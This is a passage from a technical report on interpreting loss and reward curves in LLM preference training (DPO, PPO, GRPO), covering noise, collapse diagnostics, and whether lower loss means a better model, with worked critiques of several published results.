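Xu and colleagues also found that GRPO's accuracy on MATH rose from 49% with 100 training samples to 70% with 500, then fell to 48% with 7,500. Over the same range, DPO improved from about 70% to 78%, and supervised fine-tuning from 44% to 72%. The researchers attribute GRPO's decline to equal-reward groups. They argue that the policy comes to solve some problems every time and the rest never, which leaves it with little to learn from.

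The mechanism is real, but it doesn't explain the numbers well. An equal-reward group doesn't change the policy, so a run with too many of them should stall, not get worse. The formula also depends on the difficulty of the problems, not their number, so a random sample of 500 would start with about the same share of equal-reward groups as the full 7,500. The smaller set might have contained a larger share of medium-difficulty problems, since the paper describes 500 problems that had both correct and incorrect responses. The training budget could also matter, because if both runs made the same number of updates, the run on 500 problems used each problem fifteen times as often.

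The evidence is also thin. The results table doesn't give the number of seeds or the measured share of equal-reward groups, and the second figure would test the explanation directly. It's also unclear what "accuracy" means. According to the paper's appendix, held-out evaluation checks, on 100 problems, whether the model gives a correct response a higher probability than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 50% on that test, so if the table's accuracy figures come from it, 48% and 49% are no better than chance. GRPO also doesn't train the model to do that task.

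Other work makes a general rule unlikely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models trained with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems both improved at mathematics. For now, the drop from 70% to 48% is best treated as one unexplained observation.

### Curves of performance against compute

Shape becomes much more informative when the vertical axis has the same meaning for every run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set aside 1,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps they had the policy answer each one 16 times, and plotted the share of correct answers against GPU-hours. They then fitted an S-shaped curve:

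pass rate at compute C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the main test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, leaving out the first 1,500, and continued the run to 100,000. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 0.645, and the later measurements followed it closely. When they fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same data, its ceiling was 1.0. They treat differences of less than about 0.02 as noise because three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other.

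Forecasting to twice the compute was a little easier than it sounds. With the fitted values (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the run had already made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would make 98% by 100,000. The forecast was mostly that the pass rate would level off, which is still useful to know, since the power law's prediction was wrong on this point.

The fits also show why an early lead can mislead. Khatri and colleagues compared batches of 512 and 2,048 responses. If we assume that both runs start at a pass rate of 0.30, their fitted values give the following:

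| Responses per batch | Fitted ceiling A | Pass rate at 5,000 GPU-hours | Pass rate at 50,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.605 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 0.645 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Anyone who stopped both runs at 5,000 GPU-hours would choose the smaller batch, although its ceiling is lower by twice the margin of error.

The same approach can be used to compare loss functions whose logged values aren't directly comparable. Early in the study, CISPO reached a clearly higher ceiling than DAPO. After the other improvements to the training recipe, the two ceilings were about the same and CISPO was only more efficient, with a B of 2.01 against 1.77 for DAPO. Even a fair comparison of two losses can therefore depend on the rest of the recipe. In the early experiments, dropping groups whose responses all received the same reward also raised the ceiling.

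A good fit doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Cheng and colleagues fitted the first 200 steps of their GRPO runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted almost perfectly, and they diverged only when the runs continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable on mathematics tests but less so on coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more.

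A fitted curve also cannot predict that a run will become unstable. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, a standard GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more responses hit the length limit.

Each curve also comes from only one configuration of a method. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* compares ways to choose training prompts and reports that changing the learning rate or the number of prompts per step could change which one appeared better. A published curve for "GRPO" may therefore reflect those two settings as much as GRPO itself.

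## Judging noise and stability

The mean reward in a GRPO log can rise from 0.50 to 0.55 between two steps without any change in the policy. To tell whether a rise, dip or spike means anything, a reader needs to know how much the curve moves by chance. The sources of this noise differ between the two families of methods.

### Where the noise comes from

In DPO and its relatives, most of the noise within a run comes from which pairs fall in each batch. DPO has no such noise at the first step, because every pair has a loss of 0.693, but the noise appears as the margins spread out. Suppose half the pairs have reached βΔ = 2, where the loss is 0.127, and the other half are still at 0.693. The mean loss is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.28. A batch of 8 pairs, the default on one GPU in Hugging Face's TRL library, then has a standard error (the typical gap between a sample's average and the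 true one) of 0.10. TRL's DPO trainer logs an average over 10 steps by default, which reduces the standard error to about 0.03. A fall from 0.43 to 0.40 between two logged points could therefore be chance. Computing the loss on the same held-out pairs at every checkpoint removes this noise.

PPO and GRPO runs have similar noise from the choice of prompts, and sampling the responses adds more. A response to the same prompt can earn a reward of 1 at one step and 0 at the next. Rewards also contain errors. A reward model that overrates long answers does so at every step, so averaging over more steps doesn't remove the error. Because the data change with the policy, the amount of noise also changes during the run.

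### An estimate for the mean reward

If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half the answers are correct, the standard deviation of a single reward is 0.5. A batch of 32 prompts with 8 responses each has 256 responses. If they are independent, the standard error of the mean reward is 0.5/√256, or about 0.03.

Responses to the same prompt aren't independent draws from the whole dataset, because some prompts are easier than others. The variance of the mean reward is

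(W + mV)/B,

where B is the total number of responses, m is the number per prompt, W is the average variance of rewards within a prompt, and V is the variance of the pass rate between prompts. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 10%, W is 0.09 and V is 0.16, so the standard error is 0.073. The table assumes that each batch draws its prompts at random.

| Pass rates of the prompts | Standard error, one step | Standard error, average of 20 steps |
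|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | 0.073 | 0.016 |
| Half 100%, half 0% | 0.088 | 0.020 |

So the rise from 0.50 to 0.55 is well within the noise if prompts vary a lot in difficulty.

The gradient has the same structure. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, prove that for a fixed total number of responses and a fixed baseline, the gradient is least noisy with one response per prompt. In their test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, eight responses per prompt gave a consistently noisier gradient than one at the same total, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains. GRPO still needs more than one response per prompt because it uses the group average as its baseline. The experiment could use one because it computed the baselines from separate responses.

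Noise also depends on the pass rate. If every prompt has a pass rate of 95%, the standard error for one step is 0.014, less than half its value at 50%. The reward curve therefore gets smoother as the policy improves. It also gets smoother if the policy gets much worse, and if the policy never answers correctly, the curve is flat at 0.

### What smoothing hides

Averaging the reward over 20 steps is useful when the policy barely changes during those steps. If the reward is rising by 0.005 per step, the average of the last 20 steps is about 0.05 below the current value. That error is several times larger than the 0.007 of noise that remains after averaging.

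Smoothing also makes a brief, severe spike look like a mild, prolonged problem. If a DPO loss sits at 0.5 and jumps to 10 for one step, a 20-step average shows a plateau at 0.98 that lasts for 20 steps. Averaging over seeds (runs that differ only in their random choices) can hide even more. If two runs have a reward of 0.6 and a third has collapsed to 0, the mean is 0.4, which is not close to the reward of any run.

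Turning off smoothing in a dashboard doesn't undo the averaging in the log itself. The general trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library logs every 500 steps by default, compared with every 10 for the DPO trainer, so the general trainer's curve will look smoother for the same run.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Papers call a method stable for at least three different reasons, and each needs different evidence.

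| Meaning of "stable" | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The curve is smooth within a run | Unsmoothed loss and gradient norm |
| Runs with different seeds agree | Final scores on the same test, listed for each seed |
| The policy doesn't collapse | Reward, entropy, response length and sample responses |

A smooth loss doesn't rule out collapse. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter model that collapsed at step 20. From step 21 to step 70, the policy loss was exactly 0 and the gradient norm was about 0.003, down from 0.15, because all four responses to each prompt had become nearly identical, leaving no differences in reward to learn from. The KL penalty still had an effect, reducing the KL term from 0.74 to 0.055. This was the lowest final value of the experiment's five rounds of training, so a reader who compared only final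 KL values might have picked the collapsed policy as the most stable.

A healthy GRPO run can also have a loss of 0, as the formulas predict, so the gradient norm is a better clue than the loss to whether a run is healthy. Its normal size varies between models and settings, so readers need to compare it with earlier values from the same run.

*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of collapse. A run collapses at a given step if the reward falls within 50 steps to less than half its value at that step, and stays below that level for at least 10 steps in a row. In four combinations of model and dataset, entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed.

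To test whether entropy mattered, they estimated how each token's update would change entropy and removed the updates that would raise it most. All four runs then stayed stable to the end of the plots. When they also removed the updates that would lower entropy most, all four collapsed earlier than with no filter. One run on competition mathematics broke down at about step 250 instead of 500. These results are good evidence that rising entropy helps cause such collapses. But they deliberately chose settings that collapse, with four updates per batch, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

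Entropy can also fall too far, as it probably did in the run with identical responses. Verma describes both failures in successive versions of one search agent, so an alarm for only one of them isn't enough.

### Four methods, one reward model

A small experiment by Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, shows that a calm loss curve can be weak evidence of the other kinds of stability. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset with PPO, GRPO and a variant of each, using three seeds per method and the same frozen reward model throughout. Each run had 500 steps, with four prompts per step and four passes over each batch.

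The variants, PPO-OR and GRPO-OR, replace the clipped loss with a squared distance. ("OR" stands for Output Reset, a technique from training classifiers.) The loss for a token is

[max(0, 0.2 − s · log ρ)]²,

where s is the sign of the advantage and ρ is the usual probability ratio. The loss reaches 0 once the token's log-probability has moved by 0.2 in the right direction.

| Method | Final reward score, mean ± standard deviation | Policy loss near the end | Policy movement |
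|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.195 ± 0.110 | Near zero | 0.3–0.5 |
| PPO-OR | 0.500 ± 0.158 | Near zero | 0.3–0.5 |
| GRPO | 0.488 ± 0.080 | Highly variable, with peaks in the hundreds | About 5–13 |
| GRPO-OR | 0.457 ± 0.027 | Near zero | About 5–13 |

GRPO had by far the noisiest loss and nearly the highest score. PPO and PPO-OR both had losses with little noise, but PPO had the lowest score and PPO-OR varied the most across seeds.

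Rane and colleagues warn against comparing raw losses, because the two kinds of objective have different units and scales. At the first update on a batch, log ρ is 0, so the OR loss is 0.04 for every token with a nonzero advantage. On an axis that runs into the hundreds, 0.04 looks like zero even if the policy has learned nothing. The clipped loss has no upper limit. In a group of two responses with different rewards, the advantages are normally +0.71 and −0.71, however small the difference. A token with an advantage of −0.71 and a log-ratio of 8 adds about 2,100 to the sum, and if one token in ten does this, the average loss exceeds 200.

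The last column gives the average absolute log-ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the batch. It isn't a KL divergence or a measure of distance from the reference model. A value of 0.5 means a token's probability changed by a factor of about 1.6, while 5 means a factor of about 150, which is a lot for four passes over one small batch. We can't determine the cause from this experiment, but it would be useful to check the log-ratio before the first update on each batch. It should be zero, and if it isn't, the code may be computing the two probabilities differently.

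The scores don't show that GRPO is better than PPO. GRPO used groups of only two responses because GPU memory was limited, and its responces could have at most 64 tokens, against 128 for PPO. The scores come from the same reward model used to train the policies, which matched human preferences on only 60–61% of its own training pairs. Each seed's final score uses only the responses from the last training step, four for PPO and eight for GRPO, so PPO's average of 0.195 covers only twelve responses.

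Within each family the comparison is fairer, but three seeds are too few to measure a spread. GRPO-OR's standard deviation was a third of GRPO's, but if the two methods had the same spread and the scores were normally distributed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in five. Rane and colleagues therefore don't claim that GRPO-OR is more stable in general.

### A DPO loss that began at 4.95

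The opposite mistake is to see convergence in a curve that should have caused concern early on. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 11,000 preference pairs with β = 0.1. They take the falling loss as a sign that the model was "converging and learning effectively".

In the sample log from Thinking Machines, the learning rate was 0.000009 and the loss was still 0.684 after 8% of the run, just below the usual starting value of 0.693. The first loss that Yu and colleagues reported, less than 2% of the way through their run, was 4.95. If we assume that every pair has the same margin, we can invert the DPO formula to calculate that margin from each of their losses.

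| Step | Reported loss | Implied margin Δ, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.95 | −49 |
| 1,500 | 6.38 | −64 |
| 2,500 | 2.25 | −21 |
| 4,500 | 33.7 | −337 |
| 11,500 | 1.02 | −6 |
| 30,500 | 0.015 | +42 |

The first five margins have the wrong sign. Yu and colleagues describe the loss of 1.02 at step 11,500 as an improvement, but it is worse than an untrained model's loss.

Three passes over 11,000 pairs is 33,000 pairs, and the log runs to at least step 30,500, so the trainer must have used about one pair per step. The reported batch size of 500 is probably the logging interval. If so, each logged loss is an average over about 500 pairs. A single pair can't explain the spike, because it would need a loss of more than 16,000, or a margin of about −166,000 nats, on responses of at most 1,024 tokens, so many pairs must have had high losses in the same interval.

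Several faults could produce such a curve:

- **The learning rate was too high.** The paper gives it as "5*10e-5", which is 0.0005 if read literally and 0.00005 if it means 5e-5. Hugging Face suggests about 0.00001 for adapters such as the one used here. With one pair per step, each update would also have been very noisy.
- **The reference model didn't match the starting model.** The policy was compressed to 4-bit precision, and a reference loaded differently would give nonzero margins from the start.
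- **The logged number wasn't the plain DPO loss.** The paper mentions an additional KL penalty. It may just mean β, but a separate penalty would raise the total.
- **The program added up losses instead of averaging them.** Eight untrained pairs would sum to 5.5. The step count makes this less likely, because it leaves no room for several pairs per update.

Yu and colleagues suggest learning-rate anomalies, data problems or a momentary hardware fault as possible causes of the spike. The learning rate seems the most likely, because it could explain both the bad first pass and the very low losses later. The log of the first few steps would help settle the question. If the loss started at a normal level and then rose quickly, that would point to the learning rate.

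The final loss of 0.015 doesn't show that the model converged either. By step 30,500 the model was on its third pass over the training pairs, so it may have memorised them. The researchers set aside 2,750 pairs for validation but report no loss on them. On 100 questions from another dataset, the model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, fell from 0.30 before training to 0.23 after. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, but the drop doesn't support the claim that the model was learning effectively.

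### What to check after a spike

Before looking for a cause, find out how many steps the logged point averages, and whether the run resumed or changed a setting there. For a preference loss, the next checks use metrics that TRL's DPO trainer already logs:

1. Compare `rewards/margins` with `rewards/accuracies`, the share of pairs with a positive margin. If the margin drops sharply and the accuracy hardly moves, a few pairs are probably responsible. If both drop, the policy has changed.
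2. Look at `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected`. If both fall steeply, the policy is moving away from all the text in the dataset.
3. Check the learning rate and the gradient norm. Hugging Face logs the norm before clipping it to a default maximum of 1.0, so a logged norm of 50 doesn't mean that the update was 50 times too large.
4. Score the same pairs with checkpoints from before and after the spike. If the loss is high under both, inspect the pairs for swapped labels or cut-off text. If it's high only under the later one, the updates did the damage, and a lower learning rate or a larger batch may help.

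For PPO and GRPO, a spike in the loss matters less than what happens around it, so the order is different:

1. Look at the reward. If it continues as before, the spike may have come from a few large ratios or, in PPO's total loss, from the value model.
2. Check the probability ratios. Hugging Face advises that PPO's `val/ratio` should stay around 1.0 and treats values such as 2.0 or 1,000 as too high. For GRPO, look at the `clip_ratio` metrics.
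3. If a separate engine generates the responses, look at its mismatch with the trainer in the steps before the spike. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that this was often the earliest sign of collapse.
4. Look for a sharp change in entropy, in either direction, and in response length.
5. Check the gradient norm and Hugging Face's `frac_reward_zero_std`. If the first is close to zero and the second close to 1, the policy has probably stopped learning.
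6. Read some responses from before and after the spike, next to their rewards.

If the policy has collapsed, restarting from a checkpoint saved before the first of these metrics went wrong is safer than using the last checkpoint before the reward fell, which may already be damaged.

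## Whether a lower loss means a better model

People may prefer the responses of an earlier checkpoint even when the loss falls smoothly and the run shows no sign of collapse. So far, this report has mostly compared runs with different settings. This section keeps the method and β fixed because the loss is most likely to track quality under those conditions.

### A worse DPO loss with a better win rate

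*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) constructs small cases in which a lower DPO loss does not mean a higher win rate. In one, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. People prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry model they prefer A to C 93% of the time. The starting model rarely writes A, the best answer.

The table compares four policies that training might produce. Each win rate is against the starting model, and a tie counts as half a win. The loss uses a β of 1. Each pair in the loss has one response from the policy and one from the starting model, and the labels follow the true preferences.

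| | Probabilities of A, B, C | DPO loss | Win rate | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.693 | 50% | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.69 | 51% | 0.02 |
| Policy 2 | 0.8, 0.001, 0.199 | 0.86 | 78% | 1.52 |
| Policy 3 | 0.6, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.59 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Policy 4 | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 | 0.64 | 71% | 0.86 |

Policy 2 has a worse loss than Policy 1 but wins far more often. (For these two, Zhang and Ranganath print losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 54% and 67%. Those figures don't follow from the probabilities they give, so the table uses recalculated ones. The conclusion is the same either way.)

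The DPO loss measures how well the policy predicts human choices, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. Policy 2 has made B 500 times less likely than before and C only half as likely. Under DPO, this implies that people prefer B to C 0.4% of the time, when they actually do so 60% of the time. Pairs of B and C make up only a tenth of the comparisons but account for well over a third of the loss. A similar share comes from pairs of A and B, where the implied preference for A is 99.98% instead of 90%. The win rate depends on how often the policy writes A, not on these predictions. A beats the starting model 87% of the time, compared with 50% for B and 41% for C.

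DPO is supposed to discourage moving far from the starting model, and Policy 2 has moved much further than Policy 1. But distance can't explain why Policy 3 has a lower loss than Policy 4, since Policy 3 has moved slightly further and also has a slightly lower win rate. DPO is meant to maximize the reward minus β times the KL divergence, and by that measure the policy with the higher loss is better in both comparisons. With C's reward set to zero, Policy 2 scores 0.56 to Policy 1's 0.48, and Policy 4 scores 0.77 to Policy 3's 0.72.

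Supervised fine-tuning has a different limitation. Suppose a trainer samples pairs from the starting model and fine-tunes on the answers that people choose. Zhang and Ranganath prove that even a perfect fit has a win rate of only

0.5 + 2 × (variance of the answers' win rates),

where each answer counts in proportion to how often the starting model writes it. In this example that comes to 53%. The policy with the lowest possible supervised loss would therefore do worse than Policies 2, 3 and 4.

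### Rankings that DPO rarely corrects

Toy cases prove that the loss can mislead, but they don't show how often it does. The 2024 paper *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured the ranking accuracy of real models, which is the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

The study included four models that already had preference training or similar tuning: Llama 2 7B Chat, Tülu 2 7B DPO, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT. They ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly on the AlpacaFarm validation set. Perfect training on perfect data would have given a median of 93–99% over a range of β values.

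Response length probably explains part of a score below 50%, so such a score isn't clear evidence that a model favors bad answers. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. After dividing by length, the four models scored 53–54%, which is still close to guessing.

The explanation lies in the reference model. DPO rewards a larger margin over the reference, whichever response the reference prefers. If the reference favours the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair has fallen to

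log(1 + e^(−βc)).

At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.37 for c = 8, 0.13 for c = 20 and 0.007 for c = 50. A loss of 0.2 on a pair could therefore mean a correct ranking or a badly wrong one.

The researchers ran DPO for five epochs on Pythia-2.8B with the HH-RLHF dataset. When held-out loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs already ranked correctly. The main results also held for GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, with three seeds each, though always on the same dataset.

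A model that ranks existing responses poorly can still write good ones, so the study also used GPT-4 to judge 500 responses from checkpoints of a one-epoch Pythia run. Early on, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the policy moved away from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling at that point, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting, and the loss curve would not have shown when to stop training.

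### How the chosen response can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. It can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. In this example β is 1 and every label favours the chosen response:

| | Chosen | Rejected | A third response, absent from the data | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.693 |
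| After training | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.158 |

The chosen response has lost 85% of its probability and the rejected one about 97%. This counts as a large improvement under the loss. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the lost probability has gone to a response that is not included in the loss and may be worse than both.

Zhang and Ranganath describe such a case to show that sampling the training pairs from the starting model isn't enough, because those pairs cover what the model used to write, which may differ from what it writes now. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* cites several earlier reports of real DPO runs in which both likelihoods fell.

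A fall in the chosen response's probability can be harmless. A long response has many close paraphrases, and the policy may have moved probability to better versions of the same answer. The log-probabilities alone don't show whether it has done this or moved probability to nonsense.

### When DPO and reward-based training have the same target

DPO's derivation starts from the objective of reward-based training, which first trains a reward model and then maximises its score less a KL penalty. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that the two approaches reach equally good policies if the models are expressive enough and the preference data unlimited. With unlimited data, the labels for each pair match the true preference rates, and the DPO loss is lowest at a finite margin equal to the true reward difference divided by β.

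Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that there is a further condition. Under reward-based training, the best policy's preference for the chosen response, in nats, is

reference model's preference + (reward difference)/β.

If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, the best policy will favour it too. Suppose the reference model favours it by 8 nats, β is 0.1, and 60% of people prefer the chosen response, which implies a reward difference of 0.41. Dividing 0.41 by β gives a correction of about 4 nats, so the best policy still favours the rejected response by about 4 nats. Yang and colleagues say that DPO and reward-based training are equivalent if and only if the best policy never favours the rejected response for any pair in the dataset.

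The best policy can indeed favor the response people like less. The "if and only if" is harder to accept. With unlimited labels, DPO and reward-based training have the same target in this example, a 4-nat margin, even though the condition fails. With one fixed label per pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so its target differs from that of reward-based training even where the condition holds. The proof that the condition is necessary relies on this unlimited growth, which has nothing to do with the reference model's ranking. The condition is better understood as a test of whether the shared target ranks the pair correctly.

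Yang and colleagues report that the condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The average correction was 0.20 nats, while the reference model's preferences had a standard deviation of 47 nats. Most of the failing pairs are therefore ones the reference model ranks wrongly, which suggests that the problem from 2024 persists in a newer model.

The correction looks too small. At β = 0.1, it implies an average reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model means that people prefer the chosen response 50.5% of the time. If people typically preferred it 75% of the time, the correction would be 11 nats. Even with that correction, the condition would fail for about 37% of pairs, assuming a roughly normal spread, so the broad finding still holds.

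They also made the reference model worse on purpose, by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and then ran DPO on the rest. Many pairs moved towards the right order but stalled just short of it, so their loss fell while the policy still ranked them wrongly. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for a variant that adds an extra margin for each pair. The runs with more corruption also had less data left for preference training, so the trend across the three levels is hard to interpret. The gap between the methods at each level is more convincing.

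Real models also have limited capacity. Shi and colleagues show that if the policy can't represent the ideal solution but the reward model can represent the true reward, reward-based training does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better. In the reverse case, DPO does at least as well as reward-based training. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) also treats limited capacity as a source of error in DPO and proposes a correction based on how the reward-based objective behaves near the starting policy.

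Limited data can also make the methods perform differently. In one construction by Shi and colleagues, the true reward depends on only k of d features. DPO's error with n samples is at least of order d/n, while the error of a suitable reward model can be as low as about k · log(d)/n. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, that is roughly a hundredfold difference, ignoring constants. You can't tell from the DPO loss which of these situations a run is in.

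Training on fresh responses helps in some cases. Shi and colleagues prove that, with a particular way of sampling pairs from the current policy, the gradient of the online DPO loss approximates the gradient of the true objective, up to a scale factor. The approximation requires the policy's implied rewards to already be close to the true ones. Because the result covers only the gradient, the logged loss still may not track the model's quality.

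### Policy-gradient losses and the true reward

A policy-gradient loss isn't meant to measure quality, but its gradient is supposed to point towards higher reward. *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested this on simulated robots, using PPO and TRPO, an earlier method that limits each update with an explicit KL constraint.

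Standard implementations estimated each gradient from about 2,000 pairs of a situation and an action. Ilyas and colleagues compared such estimates with a near-exact gradient computed from ten million pairs. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid body, the estimates were often almost uncorrelated with the near-exact gradient, even while the policy was still improving. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so even slight agreement with the true gradient can add up over many steps.

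They then compared the surrogate reward, which is the policy loss with its sign reversed, with the true reward. They moved the policy's parameters along the direction of an actual update and measured both rewards at each point, using a million state-action pairs to estimate the true reward. Early in training the two rose together. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. More data largely removed this mismatch for TRPO but not for PPO, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation.

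These were small networks learning to move from scratch, whereas alignment training starts from a capable language model. The numbers probably don't transfer, but in both settings a lower policy loss after an update is no evidence that the update helped.

Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with language models give some support to the view that a lower loss means a better model. They trained Pythia-2.8B with PPO in 72 settings, varying the dataset, the KL coefficient, the source of the preference estimates and the way the objective transformed them. Settings with a lower training loss tended to have a higher win rate on test prompts (p = 0.00008). The win rate was more closely related to the training loss than to any of the design choices they tested.

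With 72 points, that p-value corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.45, so the loss accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the ranks. That is enough to flag a run that went badly, but not to choose between two good ones. Zhang and Ranganath take the result as evidence that optimising well mattered more than the exact objective. The result is surprising because the objectives' losses should differ in scale, and it can't extend to a GRPO run whose loss is zero by construction.

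### When held-out loss is useful

Held-out loss has worked better as a warning of overfitting than as a way to choose the best checkpoint. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* uses the lowest held-out loss to mark the start of overfitting, but in its one-epoch run, the win rate began to fall while the held-out loss was still improving. The point of lowest held-out loss is therefore better treated as the latest point to stop training than as the best one.

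Zhang and Ranganath similarly recommend, on theoretical grounds, choosing DPO checkpoints by a measure other than loss, such as win rate. They suggest that the mismatch explains why stopping after one epoch, well before any sign of overfitting, can work better than picking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

Among checkpoints of one run, scored on the same held-out pairs, the loss is more trustworthy while the policy is still close to the reference model. In the Pythia runs, this was when ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. The loss is also more trustworthy when the held-out responses resemble what the policy now writes, because otherwise it can miss probability that has moved to other responses. It also helps if the reference model already ranks the pairs correctly, because any loss below 0.693 on such a pair means a positive margin, and so the policy ranks the pair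 correctly too.

The last guarantee applies to each pair, not to the average. If half the pairs have a loss of 0.1 and the other half have a loss of 0.9, the average is 0.5, but the pairs in the second half have negative margins.

There is also a mathematical case for the loss. For a variant of DPO, Yang and colleagues prove that a policy whose training loss is close to the best achievable must also have log-probability gaps close to those of the best-fitting policy, on average over the dataset. The typical distance is at most proportional to

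√(excess loss / κ),

where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the pairs, and p is the probability that the best-fitting policy assigns to the recorded choice. The bound is about five times looser when the most extreme p is 0.99 than when every p is 0.5. So a low loss means most when preferences are mixed and the loss hasn't saturated. Even then, the result covers only the responses in the dataset.

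### What to log beside the loss

Besides the loss, a DPO run needs records of at least the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, accuracy on held-out pairs, and samples of the policy's own text.

TRL already logs the average chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Their change since the first step matters more than their level, which depends on response length. Most people expect DPO to raise the chosen value and lower the rejected one. If both fall, someone should read the policy's current outputs. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses may help, because that loss rises when they become less likely.

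Two measures of accuracy are easy to confuse. TRL's `rewards/accuracies` is the fraction of pairs with a positive margin relative to the reference model, whereas ranking accuracy is the fraction in which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. If the rejected response is 8 nats more likely under the reference model and training produces a margin of 5, it is still 3 nats more likely under the policy, so the pair is correct by the first measure and wrong by the second. Computing ranking accuracy requires the log-probabilities for each pair, because the logged averages don't show how many pairs are in the right order.

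Ranking accuracy is more informative when reported separately for pairs that the reference model ranked correctly and pairs it ranked wrongly, because an overall score of 60% could come almost entirely from pairs the reference model already ranked correctly. With 1,000 held-out pairs, the standard error at 60% is about 1.5 percentage points, so a rise from 60% to 61% between checkpoints could easily be chance.

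Neither accuracy depends on the responses the policy generates. To check those, the trainer should save responses to the same few dozen prompts at every checkpoint, with the same sampling temperature and length limit. The prompts should come from outside the training set, and some should be unlike it. Reading the responses side by side is slow, but it can reveal repetition, padding or a change of language that the loss on fixed pairs would miss. In the three-response example, a handful of samples would have been enough to reveal the problem, because nine in ten would have been the response that never appeared in the data.

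## How to compare methods on common measures

Saved responses can show that one run went wrong, but to rank DPO against PPO or GRPO, the runs have to differ only in the method, and the measure has to mean the same thing for all of them. Two recent studies come close to meeting the first condition. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained about 240 models with a single codebase. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, put eight preference losses through the same pipeline. Their results, and some of the things that went wrong, illustrate many of the steps below.

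### The steps in order

1. Fix the starting model, the data and the prompts. ORPO normally trains a base model directly, with a supervised term in its loss. In one test by Gorbatovski and colleagues, that version had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO, which started from a fine-tuned model, reached 23.4%. Given the same fine-tuned start and no supervised term, ORPO reached 24.1%. Letting each method pick its own best-looking start doesn't work either. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, for one small Qwen model, the fine-tuning method with the best scores before reinforcement learning had the worst scores after it.

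2. Tune every method equally. Each should get the same number of trials over the settings that matter to it, and the choice should rest on prompts that play no part in the final score. On a summarisation task, tuning β alone raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points. It raised that of ASFT, a loss that scores chosen and rejected responses separately, by 43.4 points. Without tuning, those gaps would have looked like differences between methods. Using one β for everything isn't equal tuning, because β multiplies a different quantity in each loss.

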